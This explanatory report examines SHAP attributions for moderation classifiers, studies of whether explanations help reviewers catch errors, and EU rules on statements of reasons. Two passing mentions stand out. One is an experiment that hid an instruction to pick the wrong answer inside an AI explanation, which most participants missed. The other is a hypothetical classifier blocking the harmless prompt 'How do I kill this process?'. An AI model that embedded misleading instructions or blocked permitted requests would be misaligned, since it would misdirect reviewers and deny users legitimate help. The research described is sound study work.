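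A count would make the diagnosis much stronger. Political names would be a likely cause of the false positives if, for example, 40% of the wrongly flagged comments mentioned a politician but only 10% of the correctly passed ones did. They would not be if the share was 40% in both groups. The classifier flagged 3% of the harmless comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones, so a developer should probably start with the indirect insults. Dhara and Sheth describe the errors as balanced because they compare the numbers of false positives and false negatives, which are almost equal, rather than the rates.

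Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues studied a related task, detecting spam and phishing emails, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Their best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, had an F1 score of 0.91 on a mix of three email datasets. One of its errors was to classify a SearchSecurity newsletter as legitimate when the dataset labels it as spam. SHAP showed that "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the model towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR".

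From this and similar cases, Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model treats a professional style as a sign of legitimacy. That would be a serious weakness, since phishers can write professionally. But they inspected the plots of selected examples by hand, and a sponsored newsletter about computer security might well be legitimate. A direct test would be to rewrite phishing emails in a more professional style, keep the links and requests the same, and see whether the model classifies more of them as legitimate. They studied the model's attention in a similar way, by adding a generic greeting, a suspicious link or urgent language to a legitimate email, but they didn't test style.

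Bobe and colleagues also found 9,834 emails, out of 54,743, where the model's prediction differed from the dataset's label with more than 91% confidence. They treat these as possible labeling mistakes, and some clearly are. One is a classic advance-fee scam labeled as legitimate, in which SHAP highlights "transaction" and "confidence". But others may be confident errors by the model, especially if it relies on a bad rule about style. SHAP can't distinguish labeling mistakes from model errors, and they acknowledge that people would have to read the emails.

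They suggest adding up SHAP values over thousands of failures to get a ranked list of suspect features, much as Hartmann and colleagues did for hate speech. For a moderation system, the list should also cover correct decisions, so the auditor can see which words are unusually influential in the errors.

### From thousands of texts to one

SHAP estimates can be too noisy to explain one post but still reveal a real pattern across many. Suppose the estimated SHAP value of "gay" in a single text is typically off by 0.2 because of random sampling. If the true value is 0.1, the bar could easily come out blue instead of red. Averaging over 1,000 texts with independent errors reduces the typical error to 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006, so the average would be clearly positive. Averaging doesn't remove errors that push every estimate the same way, such as those caused by the mask token affecting a service's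 scores in an odd way, so the auditor still needs to confirm the pattern by swapping words.

A pattern can also have exceptions, as the averages from removal tests do. If changing "gay" to "straight" cleared 700 of 1,000 wrongly flagged posts, the developer should fix the problem, but a particular user's post could still be one of the 300 that stayed flagged. Swapping the word in that post and running the system again would show whether the change clears it.

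The auditor also starts with labels that people have assigned, however imperfectly, whereas in an appeal the user and the company disagree about the label. The company might reply that 95% of flagged posts containing a certain slur are hateful. That is relevant evidence, but it comes from people who read the posts, and SHAP adds nothing to it.

Diagnostic findings are more useful for challenging removals than for defending them. If an audit shows that a service gives too much weight to the word "gay", the company has good reason to send flagged posts containing it to a human reviewer and to recheck those it has already removed, even without knowing exactly why the service flagged each one. A wrong diagnosis would waste some of the reviewers' time, but rejecting an appeal because of a misleading plot would keep a harmless post offline.

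## Do attributions help people catch the classifier's mistakes?

A moderator who reviews flagged posts improves on the classifier only by disagreeing with it when it is wrong. Most experiments have not found that attributions help people do this, even though a long bar on an innocent word is a reason to overrule the label. Explanations often make people faster or more confident, but they rarely make them better at telling the classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones.

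### Highlighted words in toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran the first experiment on this question in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They took 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and had 54 people rate each one. Another 480 people then read 48 comments each and guessed what share of the raters had called each comment toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or more. Asking about the raters gave each guess a right answer, even though toxicity is a matter of opinion. Participants earned five cents for each correct guess.

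Carton and colleagues chose many comments that their classifier got wrong so that participants would have mistakes to catch. The classifier picked the right range for only 37.5% of the comments, and the instructions warned participants that it was "not entirely reliable".

The highlights came from an attention model, not from SHAP. One neural network selects words from the comment, and a second network scores the comment from those words alone. Participants saw the selected words in red. Of two variants that marked less text, one kept only the most telling passage, and the other marked words that a separate, simpler model treats as toxic regardless of context. Each row of the table covers 80 participants.

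| What participants saw | Correct range | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
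| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Adding full highlights to the prediction barely changed accuracy and cut the time per comment by about 16%. But people who saw only the comment were nearly as fast. The prediction had slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and the highlights did little more than offset that delay.

Participants also chose the classifier's range more often when they could see its prediction (about 53% of comments, with or without highlights) than when they couldn't (43%). Seeing the prediction made them more accurate on comments the classifier had got right and less accurate on those it had got wrong. Highlights made no significant difference to either effect.

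The attributions did change which mistakes people made. Participants who saw highlights but no prediction missed more toxic comments and raised fewer false alarms than those who saw only the comment. Carton and colleagues suggest that readers focus on the highlighted words and overlook toxic content elsewhere. The classifier usually highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants rarely questioned the lack of highlights.

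That shift is welcome for someone appealing against a removal. Dhara and Sheth's classifier, for example, flagged 314 comments, 118 of them harmless. If reviewers made mistakes at the rates in the first two rows of the table, highlights would reduce wrongful deletions from about 21 to 16. They would also increase the toxic comments that reviewers let through from about 54 to 69.

Participants did about as well with the keyword highlights as with the full highlights, even though the keyword highlights didn't necessarily mark anything the classifier had relied on. Faithfulness therefore doesn't seem to explain the time saved. The comparison is weak, though, because the classifier rated about half the comments harmless, and those comments had few or no highlights in any version.

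This experiment didn't test some features of a force plot, such as bars of different lengths. The plot's blue bars might also remind a reviewer to consider innocent readings. The participants were untrained and judged comments without the surrounding conversation.

### Professional moderators and structured explanations

Trained moderators might use explanations better, or might not need them. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one.

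A generic explanation was the paragraph of the policy that the post had supposedly broken. A structured explanation tagged parts of the post and linked each to an element of the rule. For the post "immigrants are parasites", it would tag "immigrants" as both the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. A force plot could put long red bars on the same words, but the moderator would still have to work out what role each phrase played and which rule the post broke.

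Generic explanations had no measurable effect on speed, but structured ones saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds. With structured explanations, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, 12% became slower and the rest didn't change. All those who slowed down had seen the structured explanations first, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to the task.

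Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy. Calabrese and colleagues had planted errors to make the task realistic: 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly either. This suggests that experienced moderators who know the policy are hard to mislead, but the explanations also didn't help them catch more of the wrongly reported posts.

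In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said the same of the generic ones, which most had looked at only when in doubt.

The time saving may be hard to reproduce. Calabrese and colleagues took the structured explanations from a human-annotated dataset because the best published model for generating them had an F1 score of only 53%. They worried that they couldn't measure the value of good explanations with a tool that was wrong half the time. Newer language models can probably do better, but a company would have to measure the error rate on its own policy before expecting the same gain.

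### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can increase overreliance without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, and a moderator reviews them all.

| | Without a plot | With a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
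| Wrong flags upheld | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 82 |

The plot makes the moderator more inclined to agree with every flag. The moderator correctly removes four more harmful posts but wrongly removes four more acceptable ones, so total accuracy stays the same. A company that tracked only total accuracy would conclude that the plot was harmless, even though the number of wronged users had risen from 10 to 14.

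A SHAP force plot can make a wrong label look justified because wrong labels get bars too. If a classifier blocks "How do I kill this process?", the longest red bar will probably be on "kill", and to a reviewer in a hurry, that looks like a reason to block the prompt. To check, the reviewer has to reread the prompt, which the plot seemed to make unnecessary.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how often people give up a correct answer. Their 283 participants read data about university students and predicted who would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw each feature's importance as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. The bar charts and text used SHAP values.

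When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right, but also gave up a correct answer in 34% of cases where it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about five times as high with bar charts and six and a half times as high with text, though the true ratios could be anywhere from just above 1 to over 20. Highlighting had no significant effect.

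Text was especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience resisted the text better, but bar charts still led them to drop a correct answer in 59% of cases.

The AI raised people's overall accuracy from 65.5% for their first choices to 72.3% for their final ones. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people did not improve on its decisions, which is the purpose of having someone review them.

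Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before deciding. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. This was a hard test because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that task, which gave them little reason to read further. A moderator who already thinks a flagged post looks bad has similarly little reason to read the explanation.

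SHAP highlights on text may do less harm, but there is little evidence that they help. In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), 70 people judged whether short news items were true. When the AI's advice was wrong, their final answers matched it about 61% of the time, with or without SHAP highlights.

### Shapley explanations in risk review

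The most direct test of Shapley values on working reviewers is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk assessment. It compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Thirty-seven people, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, one of real financial transactions and the others on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Reviewers decided whether each case was risky after seeing a risk score, a bar chart of attributions and short written reasons derived from the attributions. For comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

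No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With so few reviewers, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Reviewers were less likely to decide correctly the further the model's score was from the truth, which is when a second opinion mattered most.

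Three of the eight versions still raised the odds that a reviewer reported higher confidence, by about 50% to 60%. One of them was the version that preserves correlations, which can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as in the "Klux" example. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the increase consistent, which is a little strong, since some of the other versions had almost no effect. Even so, greater confidence without greater accuracy is a problem in an appeal, because it makes a bad decision harder to change.

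Their results also weaken the case for choosing an explanation by its faithfulness score alone. The version that replaces absent features with zero scored best on a test that removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but reviewers found it the most confusing of the eight. None of the standard measures correlated positively with how clear an explanation seemed or how confident people felt. All the cases were tabular data, not text, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for language.

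### Can people tell when an explanation is wrong?

An unfaithful plot would do less damage if people noticed that something was wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using curves instead of text so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. A simulated AI sorted each curve into one of two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly drove the decision. For some participants the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch, and for others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch.

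The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. Those with fully correct heatmaps got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. The first drop could be due to chance, but accuracy had clearly declined by 70% overlap, where it was already so close to 50% that it had little room to fall further.

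Of the 51 people who saw correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, and only 14 could name the pattern it used. A heatmap shows where to look, but people still have to work out what matters there. Force plots have the same limitation, since a red bar on "custody" doesn't show how the classifier uses the word.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. Predictions were close to guesswork at 70% and 55% overlap, yet 40% and 37% of participants, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those who had correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. A moderator's impression that a plot makes sense is therefore weak evidence that the plot describes the classifier.

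Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict a simulated AI that never made mistakes, so their study doesn't show whether people can catch an AI's mistakes. Moderators also know the language they are reading, so they can spot an absurd highlight. But this helps only when the wrong explanation looks absurd. Calabrese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations led crowd workers to change their minds about whether a post was hate speech.

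### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments do find benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when people saw LIME heatmaps, by 8 when they saw similar reviews as examples, and by 7 when they saw random words highlighted.

The random highlights contained no information about the review or the model, so most of the benefit of the LIME heatmaps may have had little to do with which words they marked. Carton and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that the model in that study was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to trust it would improve their results. The same persuasion would do harm when the model is wrong, and those are the cases that matter in an appeal.

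Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed a study of sentiment in product reviews, where explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They argue that because software computes an explanation from the text and the model's prediction, it can't give an ideal reader any new information. It can help real readers only by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise miss. In their view, this accounts for the difference between the two tasks, because people miss much more when trying to spot fake reviews than when judging whether a review is favourable.

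Moderation probably falls somewhere between the two. An experienced moderator needs no help noticing a slur but might overlook a coded phrase in a long post, where a highlight could help. A highlight can't show the message the user was replying to, because the classifier's input didn't include it. The average benefit of explanations across many tasks seems small. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

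Some evidence supports SHAP itself. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with AI advice. When the AI was right, people who saw feature attributions had 1.46 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with people who saw general rules about the model. But when the AI is right, deciding correctly means agreeing with it, so this result could reflect greater trust rather than better judgment. High displayed confidence had a larger effect, nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision.

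The cases where the AI was wrong and showed low confidence are more informative. Attributions reduced the rate of copying the wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people who say they don't much enjoy demanding thinking, but raised it from about 17% to 24% among people who do. Perhaps the second group studied the attributions so closely that they persuaded themselves the AI was right. These figures rest on only 133 decisions, and a company could hardly use personality to decide which moderators see the plots. But they suggest that an average effect near zero can hide the fact that attributions help some reviewers and harm others.

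The clearest improvement on a toxicity task came from a language model, not from attributions. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained the model to point out features of a conversation that an existing recommendation tends not to account for. In a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, 232 people each judged whether 28 conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All of them saw a recommendation from one demographic group of human raters. The right answer was the majority view of a much more varied set of raters.

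| Extra help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Features chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Predictions from a strong model | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Features the recommendation tends to miss | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The strong model's predictions contained at least as much useful information as the features did, but people didn't benefit from seeing the predictions. Perhaps they could look for a specific feature of the conversation and judge it themselves, but had no way to decide between two conflicting verdicts.

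The successful help directed people to what the recommendation had left out, while an attribution directs the reviewer to what the classifier has already counted. For a flagged post, the missing information might be a sign that the user was quoting someone or replying to abuse. The experiment did not test SHAP, the recommendation came from people instead of a classifier, and 60.9% is still far from reliable. But the 11-point gain is larger than any that the toxicity experiments found for highlights.

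### What a human in the loop can correct

Companies often describe a system as having a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision or can overrule the software. These experiments suggest that this person mainly corrects errors they would have noticed without a plot. Moderators who know the policy will usually see that a slur appears in a complaint about racism, or that "kill this process" is about a computer. They are much less reliable on ambiguous posts, where they have no firm view and the classifier's label can sway their decision.

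Review still removes some errors under these conditions, but fewer when the moderator sees the plot. In the invented example of 100 flags, 20% were wrong before review. Among the flags the moderator upheld, 12% were wrong without the plot and 16% were wrong with it. A moderator's confirmation is therefore some evidence that a label is right, but it is weaker evidence if the moderator saw the label and a persuasive explanation first.

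A moderator's confirmation could be more independent if they read the post and recorded a decision before seeing the score or the plot. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. The same tendency could also lead moderators to reject good advice, and Carton and colleagues note that deciding first loses the time that highlights save. The extra seconds seem worthwhile for appeals, where there are fewer cases and the user has already objected.

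People can correct the classifier's mistakes only in posts they see. Calabrese and colleagues write that platforms usually remove a post immediately when the system flags it with high confidence, so a moderator sees a post wrongly removed this way only if the user appeals. Moderators may never see harmful posts that receive low scores.

Choosing which posts moderators review may matter more than explaining the classifier's decisions to them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or leave up much of the hate speech. In its simulation, human review works better when posts are ranked by early engagement as well as hate score. About 1,000 moderators could then prevent a large share of users' exposure to hate in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. If structured explanations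 saved each German moderator 7.4% of their time, that would add useful capacity, equal to about 80 extra moderators, but it would not make each decision more accurate.

A company can test whether its plots help moderators by mixing posts that a panel has already judged into the review queue and showing the plot for a random half of them. It would then count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags the moderators overturn in each half. If the plots help, moderators should overturn more of the wrong flags in the half with plots, but no more of the correct ones. The company would need about 390 wrongly flagged posts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong flags overturned.

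## Does a force plot meet the legal duty to give reasons?

A platform that removes a user's post in the European Union usually has to tell them why, even if software made the decision. A force plot doesn't meet that duty on its own because it shows which words moved a score. The law requires the platform to name the rule it applied and explain why the post breaks it.

### The statement of reasons

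The duty comes from Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms. A hosting service, which stores what users post, must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons if it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty has a few exceptions, such as bulk commercial spam.

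The statement has to include:

- what the service did and, where relevant, in which territory and for how long
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post
- any use of automated means to find the post or decide what to do with it
- for illegal content, the law it relied on and why the post is illegal under that law
- for content that breaks the service's terms, the term it relied on and why the post breaks it
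- how the user can challenge the decision

The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires "a reference to the contractual ground relied on" and an explanation of why the post is incompatible with it, so naming a rule is not enough. The statement of reasons must also be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 17 doesn't mention scores or attributions, so a service can comply without explaining how its classifier works. The article may not cover a chatbot that refuses to answer a prompt, because the chatbot isn't obviously restricting something it stores for the user.

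### One removed post, explained twice

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord calls his Roma tenants parasites and the council does nothing." The platform's rules ban comparing an ethnic group to parasites but allow people to report or condemn such comparisons. The classifier scores the post 0.90, and the platform automatically removes anything above 0.85. The removal is a mistake because the user was complaining about the landlord. All the numbers are invented.

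Put into words, the force plot would give the user this message:

> The score started at −3 in log-odds and ended at 2.2. "Parasites" added 3.4 and "Roma" added 1.9. "Calls" subtracted 0.4, and the other words together added 0.3.

An adequate statement of reasons might read:

> We have permanently removed your post throughout the EU. Our software found it in a routine scan and removed it before any person had read it. Nobody had reported it. Section 4 of our rules bans comparing an ethnic group to parasites, and we understood your post to call Roma people parasites. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, and qualified staff will supervise the decision on your complaint. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court.

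| Required element | Force plot | Statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Action, territory and duration | Missing | Permanent removal in the EU |
| Facts and circumstances | Partial: the words that moved the score | What the post was taken to mean, how the platform found it, and that nobody reported it |
| Use of automated means | Partial: implies that a classifier scored the post | Software found and removed the post, and no person read it |
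| Legal ground | Not needed, since the platform relied on its own terms | Not needed |
| Contractual ground and explanation | Missing | Section 4, and how the post supposedly broke it |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Missing | Complaint, dispute settlement body or court |

Five of the six elements apply to this post, and the plot doesn't fully supply any of them.

The statement is adequate, even though the removal was wrong, because it includes a claim that the user can dispute. The user can reply that the landlord called Roma people parasites and that the post was an objection to that remark. The plot contains no such claim. The word "parasites" may have added 3.4 to the log-odds, as the plot shows, and the user has no reason to deny it.

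The sentence about what the post meant is also the hardest to automate. The classifier returned only a number, so a person or another program has to work out which rule applies and how. A template could say "your post breaks our hate speech rules", but that wouldn't tell the user what the platform had misunderstood. Someone who had to explain what the post meant would probably notice that it was the landlord who made the comparison. Giving reasons can therefore prevent some mistakes, provided the platform works them out before it removes the post.

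A plot might still make a statement more specific. A user who wrote a 2,000-word post would want to know which passage caused the problem. But the platform should point to the passage that breaks the rule, which may not contain the words with the longest bars. The structured explanations that Calabrese and colleagues tested on Snapchat's moderators come closer to doing this, since they link each phrase to part of the policy.

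SHAP attributions fit some other laws better than Article 17. A US lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, and a low score doesn't count as one. Lenders usually list up to four factors that affected the score, such as high credit card balances. SHAP could help choose those factors, because the applicant is entitled to know what lowered the score. Article 17 instead requires telling the user what was wrong with the post.

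### Complaints and error rates

The user can then complain, because Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to run a free complaint system. Software can remove the post about the landlord on its own, but under Article 20(6) the platform can't decide the user's complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

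The article doesn't specify how closely a person has to look at each complaint. A reviewer who glances at a long red bar on "parasites" and confirms the removal might satisfy the wording, but the review would do little for the user. Explanations have rarely helped reviewers catch errors, so a platform that takes this duty seriously should have reviewers read the post and the complaint before they see the plot.

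Article 15 requires services to publish a report at least once a year on how they moderate content. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools, along with the safeguards the service applies. Small companies are again exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by language.

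These figures are more relevant than a force plot to whether a label is right, but they depend heavily on what the platform counts. Suppose it automatically removes 10,000 posts, 500 users complain, and it restores 200 of the posts. It could report an error rate of 2% by dividing the 200 by all removals, or 40% by dividing by complaints. Neither is a good estimate of how many removals were wrong, because many users never complain and those who do probably have better cases than average. If staff instead reviewed a random 400 of the 10,000 removals and found 48 mistakes, the estimate would be 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. Overall accuracy wouldn't be a good substitute, because it can be high even when many removals are wrong, as it was for Dhara and Sheth's classifier.

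### When data protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can give a user a further right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

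Deleting one comment will often have too small an effect to trigger Article 22. Suspending the account of someone who earns a living from it is a much stronger case. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had automatically restricted the visibility of a user's account. The court considered his use of the account for work.

A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having another organisation act on its score. Law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it to start or end a contract. If a platform routinely suspends accounts because of a score from an outside moderation service, the same reasoning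 might apply to that service. The reasoning fits less well when a platform removes one post, because that doesn't end the user's contract.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would make it easier for companies to rely on a contract when they automate decisions.

### What counts as an intelligible explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, but the score it gave her indicated very good credit.

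An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said the disclosure should include CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor in her case and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the information.

The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but left that decision to the Austrian court.

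A force plot is shorter than a formula, and the GDPR's recitals, which guide how courts interpret the regulation, encourage visual explanations where appropriate. But few users would understand a base value of −3 in log-odds. The plot also leaves out the part of the procedure where the platform removes every post scoring above 0.85. And if the bars misrepresent what the classifier depended on, that would be a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the plot wouldn't describe what the company "actually applied".

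The judges' suggestion is closer to deleting a word and running the classifier again. The platform could then write, "Without the word 'parasites', our software would have scored your post 0.15 and left it up." It can't get this number from the plot, because the bar for "parasites" doesn't show how much the score would fall without that word.

Even this clearer message wouldn't be a full statement of reasons. It would tell the user how to get past the filter, but not which rule the post broke. It would also be poor advice here, because the user needed the word to report what the landlord had said.

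Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. So when Article 15(1)(h) applies, a platform can't refuse all explanation just by calling its classifier confidential.

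### Why the AI Act doesn't cover ordinary moderation

Under the current text of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects.

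*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the relevant systems, including tools for assessing creditworthiness, filtering job applications and detecting cheating in exams, but not content moderation on platforms. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which wouldn't normally include a hate speech filter. A moderation tool could still fall under another entry if, for example, an employer used it to evaluate workers' behaviour.

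Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article therefore matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, doesn't extend Article 86 to moderation. It postpones the main rules for the systems in Annex III until December 2, 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are, so it is unclear how far people can use the right before then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, can clarify the list in Annex III but can't add to it.

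### When the company chooses the explanation

Even if the law allowed a force plot, the plot would come from the company whose decision the user is disputing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes methods such as SHAP and LIME unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain.

"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. A developer who uses SHAP to debug a classifier wants the most informative explanation available. A bank that has refused someone a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest.

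The conflict would matter less if each prediction had one correct explanation, because an outsider could then check whether the company had given it. Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models have no unique "true reason" for a prediction. Someone has to choose the method, its settings and, for SHAP, the reference data. These choices can change the result a great deal:

- Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's income prediction for the same person. SHAP gave a large attribution to the first feature, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the largest to the ninth.
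- In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

Companies can manipulate explanations, but they may not need to, because defensible choices can already produce a convenient one. A force plot adds choices about what to display. For the post about the landlord, a platform could label only "parasites" or both "parasites" and "Roma". Labelling both might lead the user to suspect that the classifier penalises posts for mentioning Roma people.

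Another result suggests that users would struggle to spot a bad model from its explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to 96% accuracy and another on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

All these examples use tables of data, so they don't show how much the choices matter for text. They also show what a company could do, not how often companies do it. A platform shares some interests with its users, because wrongful removals drive people away. But reviewing a complaint properly takes staff time, and a plot that persuades the user not to complain saves that time.

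The 2025 judgment recognises a "genuine right to an explanation" for people affected by the decisions that Article 22 covers, whereas Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right of this kind. More companies will therefore have to produce explanations, so it matters more who chooses those explanations.

### Disclosure and independent testing

One reply is that a company can give up much of this choice by publishing its method, reference input and display settings before it sees any complaints, using them for every post, and letting an outsider rerun the explanations. It then couldn't pick the most flattering plot for each user. Publishing the settings would also let people criticise them, though it wouldn't prove they were the best ones.

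According to Bordt and colleagues, an independent examiner who can only submit inputs and see the results can check whether the explanations are consistent with the model's decisions. An examiner with the source code and training data can also check whether the company implemented the method properly and chose sensible settings. Neither can show that one plausible explanation is correct and another isn't.

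They conclude that an examiner with either kind of access should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the case of the post about the landlord, an examiner could submit 200 posts that report or condemn racist remarks and 200 that make such remarks, then count how many of each the system removes. If the system removed most of both, the examiner would know that it often confuses reporting abuse with committing it, and a plot from the company would add little to that finding.

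But calling explanations "useless" at that point goes too far. Hartmann and colleagues had only the first kind of access in their audit, and SHAP still gave them useful leads. They chose and ran the method themselves, as Bordt and colleagues require for an examiner's tests.

EU law already provides for some outside scrutiny. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the trade-secret procedure in C-203/22 shows how a company can disclose details to a regulator without publishing them. Such scrutiny helps an individual user only indirectly. An audit might reveal that the platform often removes posts like the one about the landlord, but someone would still have to restore the landlord post itself.

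### How platforms explain removals

In practice, platforms explain automated removals by citing rules, not by describing how their classifiers work. Online platforms, except small companies, must send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, with personal data removed. The form has fields for the action, the legal or contractual ground, the facts, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. It has no field for a confidence score, a threshold or attributions.

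Platforms overwhelmingly cite their own terms instead of a law, and they often use the same standard text for many posts. This is understandable when a company removes millions of posts, but users can't learn from a standard text what was wrong with a particular one. The user whose account X restricted won a separate ruling in Amsterdam under the Digital Services Act. The court found that X hadn't given him an adequate statement of reasons.

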